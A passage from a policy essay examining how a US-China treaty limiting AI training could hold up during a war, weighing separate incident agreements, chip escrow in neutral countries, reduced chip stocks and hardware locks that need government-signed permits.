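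In a war between the United States and China, the most violent form of enforcement would therefore be the only one still available. Each country could call an air strike on the other's data centres a Protective Action, and would easily find grounds for suspicion once the inspectors had gone. The Council reviews such actions afterwards, but it could not condemn one without the attacker's own vote. The restrictions in Article XII might still help if the fighting were only about AI, since the attacker would have announced limited aims and a point at which it would stop, but a war over Taiwan would have much wider aims from the start.

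The guarantee of Belgium had a similar defect in 1914, when one of the guarantors invaded, but Britain was still outside the war and able to act. Drafters could try to give an AI agreement a similar outside party by adding neutral states to the Council and transferring its powers to them if the United States and China fought each other. The neutral members could keep the agreement's technical staff working, receive declarations and certify that a suspected site had shut down. But they would have few ways to make either country comply, and nobody has tested such a clause.

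### A separate agreement, and a way back

The rules most likely to survive a war, such as notifying each other of AI incidents, should probably be in a separate treaty from the training limit. The American and Russian hotlines and launch notices outlived New START partly because they rest on separate agreements. The separate treaty could be short and state that it applies in war, which would settle its legal status from the first day. But it would not stop either side from training a more powerful system.

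Scher and colleagues suggest another candidate, a promise by the two governments not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, hospitals and election systems. They propose it as an early step towards their full agreement, not as a wartime measure. The legal case for survival is stronger for a promise about conduct in war than for a cap on training. But shutting down an enemy's power grid could bring a large military advantage, and the victim might struggle to prove that AI had driven the attack.

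The governments could also promise not to attack data centres that admit neutral inspectors, much as India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Owners would then have a reason to let the inspectors stay when war broke out. However, each side would want to bomb any data centre that helped the other fight, so the promise could realistically cover only data centres that do purely civilian work. Inspectors would have trouble confirming this, because the same model can serve civilian and military users.

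Automatic resumption would do nothing on the first day, but it would spare the former enemies from having to negotiate a new treaty after the war. It works only if the treaty still exists by then. Finke proposes an agreement that ends after five years, with a two-year extension if the parties cannot yet agree on when to relax the limits. A war in the fifth year could easily keep them from agreeing to the extension, and the treaty would then expire, as the 1936 naval treaty did in 1942. Drafters could avoid this by not counting time the parties spend at war with each other toward the treaty's term. They could also require each party to declare its chips and any models it had trained within, say, 90 days of a ceasefire, though neither could be sure that the other had declared everything.

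### Fewer chips

A small stock of chips would still limit both countries after they stopped cooperating. A country with only 1,000 H100s would need about eight years for a training run that takes 100,000 of them a month. Keeping stocks low is also the physical safeguard with the best historical support. The naval powers could not quickly replace the battleships they had scrapped, and Ukraine could not take back the warheads it had sent to Russia.

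Article VI of the MIRI draft does only a little of this. It lets the Council cap annual chip production so that no party can build the capacity for a rapid breakout. But the cap is optional, needs American and Chinese agreement, and should leave room for replacing old chips and modest growth. It would therefore slow the growth of the chip stock without reducing it, and a country at war could run its factories above the cap.

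Scher and colleagues decided against stopping chip production or destroying existing chips, because they think inspectors can track the chips and check how their owners use them. That is reasonable in peacetime, but a war between the main parties would probably end the inspections.

Cutting the stock of chips would also deprive both countries of much of the AI they already use, so their governments would be reluctant to agree to it. And the fewer chips each side declares, the greater the advantage of a hidden stock. If both countries had declared only 1,000 chips, a country that had secretly kept 5,000 would have a large lead, and intelligence agencies might not find a site of that size.

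### Chips in neutral hands

Patell and Guest examine a form of escrow in which a country keeps many of its chips abroad, in a place it does not control, and uses them remotely. If the country broke its promise, the host might seize or destroy the chips. They consider a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but the same arrangement could back a limit on training. Because the owner can go on using the chips, they can stay abroad indefinitely. If the host had to return them on a fixed date, the owner could wait until then and break its promise.

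Inspectors would have to leave a site in China or the United States on the first day of a war, but they could stay at one in a neutral country. The host country could also disconnect a belligerent that started a forbidden training run.

The main weakness is that the host must be willing and able to resist both sides. Belligerents have tended to respect neutral territory when they had little to gain by entering it, and a large store of AI chips would give them more to gain. Armed forces would also not want to depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off, so they would keep enough at home for their own needs. Patell and Guest add that it is hard to decide how large the deposit should be, since a country that expects AI to make it vastly richer may not mind losing even a very large one.

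In the closest precedent, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This is good evidence that countries holding a belligerent's property will sometimes act against that belligerent. But Russia had not deposited the money as a pledge, and the risk of losing it did not prevent the invasion.

### Chips that need the other side's permission

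*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the owner uses it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how rival governments could share control of such chips:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores a digital key for each approving government in the second processor.
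2. The processor accepts new rules, such as a higher training limit, only if every approving government has signed them.
3. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, for example three months, which an internal clock measures.
4. If no signed update or extension arrives in time, the chip locks or falls back to a short list of permitted uses.

An expiry date is more dependable than a remote "stop" command, because a chip's owner could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version that limits a chip's total computation instead of how long it can run. This could matter in a war, because 100,000 H100s with three months left on a permit that set no other limits could perform about 3×10^26 FLOP. Governments could deliver new permits on physical media, so enemies would not need a network connection to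 each other, although someone might try to forge the permits.

On the first day of a war, the United States and China would presumably stop signing for each other. The chips would keep enforcing the existing rules until those expired, then either lock or allow only the permitted fallback uses. If those uses included running approved older models, most civilian services could continue, but large new training runs could not. Every other option considered here, except a small stock of chips, depends on a government at war or a neutral host deciding to uphold the limit.

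The power to switch off an enemy's chips could also help to start a war. Withholding a signature kills nobody, so a government might try it in a crisis where it would not dare to drop a bomb. Aarne and Petrie worry about a government that secretly frees its own chips and then refuses to sign permits for everyone else's. A country that feared this might attack before its permits ran out, or break the locks on its own chips, which its rival would take for the start of a secret training programme. The prospect of both countries losing much of their AI might discourage war, but only if neither had a large stock of unlocked chips, and neither could be sure that the other didn't.

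Much of the danger comes from requiring the other side's permission to keep a chip running. Aarne and Petrie mention an alternative in which any one government can extend the current rules, but changing them requires every government's signature. The United States and China could then each keep their own chips running through a war. Neither could shut down the other's chips by withholding a signature, or lift the training limit alone. The two also could not secretly share out exemptions, although one of them might keep extending the old rules after both had agreed to stricter ones.

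The main weakness of both versions is that a country could break into its own chips during a war, when it would have time and good reason to do so and no inspectors would be present. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could fully trust the locks without some inspections. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of separate locks into each chip, which would make breaking in harder. But that works only for new designs, and existing chips would remain outside the system unless their owners fitted them with other controls or destroyed them.

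Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement to be more stable if chips report what they are doing but do not refuse forbidden work. A party that detected a breach could then respond at once, without first having to unlock its own chips. In their simple model, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. This result holds if both sides value winning the AI race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and the first to break out has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. But the model also assumes that keeping the agreement preserves the balance of power, which a country losing a war could not count on. The reports would probably also stop when the fighting began. The data exchanges under New START stopped during a war in which its parties were not fighting each other. Chips that refuse forbidden work therefore seem the better choice for wartime, if anyone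 can make the locks strong enough.

That is still uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical. It adds that people have suggested sharing control among several states, but nobody has worked out the details. Scher and colleagues think secure mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop, after which manufacturers would need more time to produce new chips or adapt old ones.

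### Strict terms and willing members

The stricter an agreement is in wartime, the less likely the most powerful states are to join it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Finke surveys, requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal and keeps a withdrawing state bound if it is at war when the notice period ends. No country with nuclear weapons has signed it, though these countries would have stayed out of a complete ban whatever its withdrawal terms.

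The conventions on landmines and chemical weapons make a slightly fairer comparison, since only the landmine convention delays withdrawal during a war. The United States, Russia and China all joined the chemical weapons convention but not the landmine convention. Easier withdrawal may have helped persuade them, but they also had much less use for gas than for mines, and the chemical weapons convention provides for inspections.

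This choice is harder for AI than it was for landmines. The landmine ban has protected civilians in many countries without the great powers, but a limit on AI training would achieve little without both the United States and China, so its drafters can't accept a smaller membership in return for stricter terms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that countries would join a system of controls to keep their access to advanced chips. Chip access could attract countries that import their chips, but it gives the United States and China much less reason to accept strict terms.

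Finke expects governments to care less about keeping their freedom to leave an agreement if they seriously fear AI, and to be more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little of that freedom. A government that is only moderately worried would probably refuse a ban on withdrawing during a war, and would certainly refuse to let a rival switch off its chips. It might still sign a separate agreement on incidents and accept locks that it could renew by itself. India and Pakistan's agreement offers some evidence that an incidents agreement could last through a war, but no government has yet tried such locks, even in peacetime.
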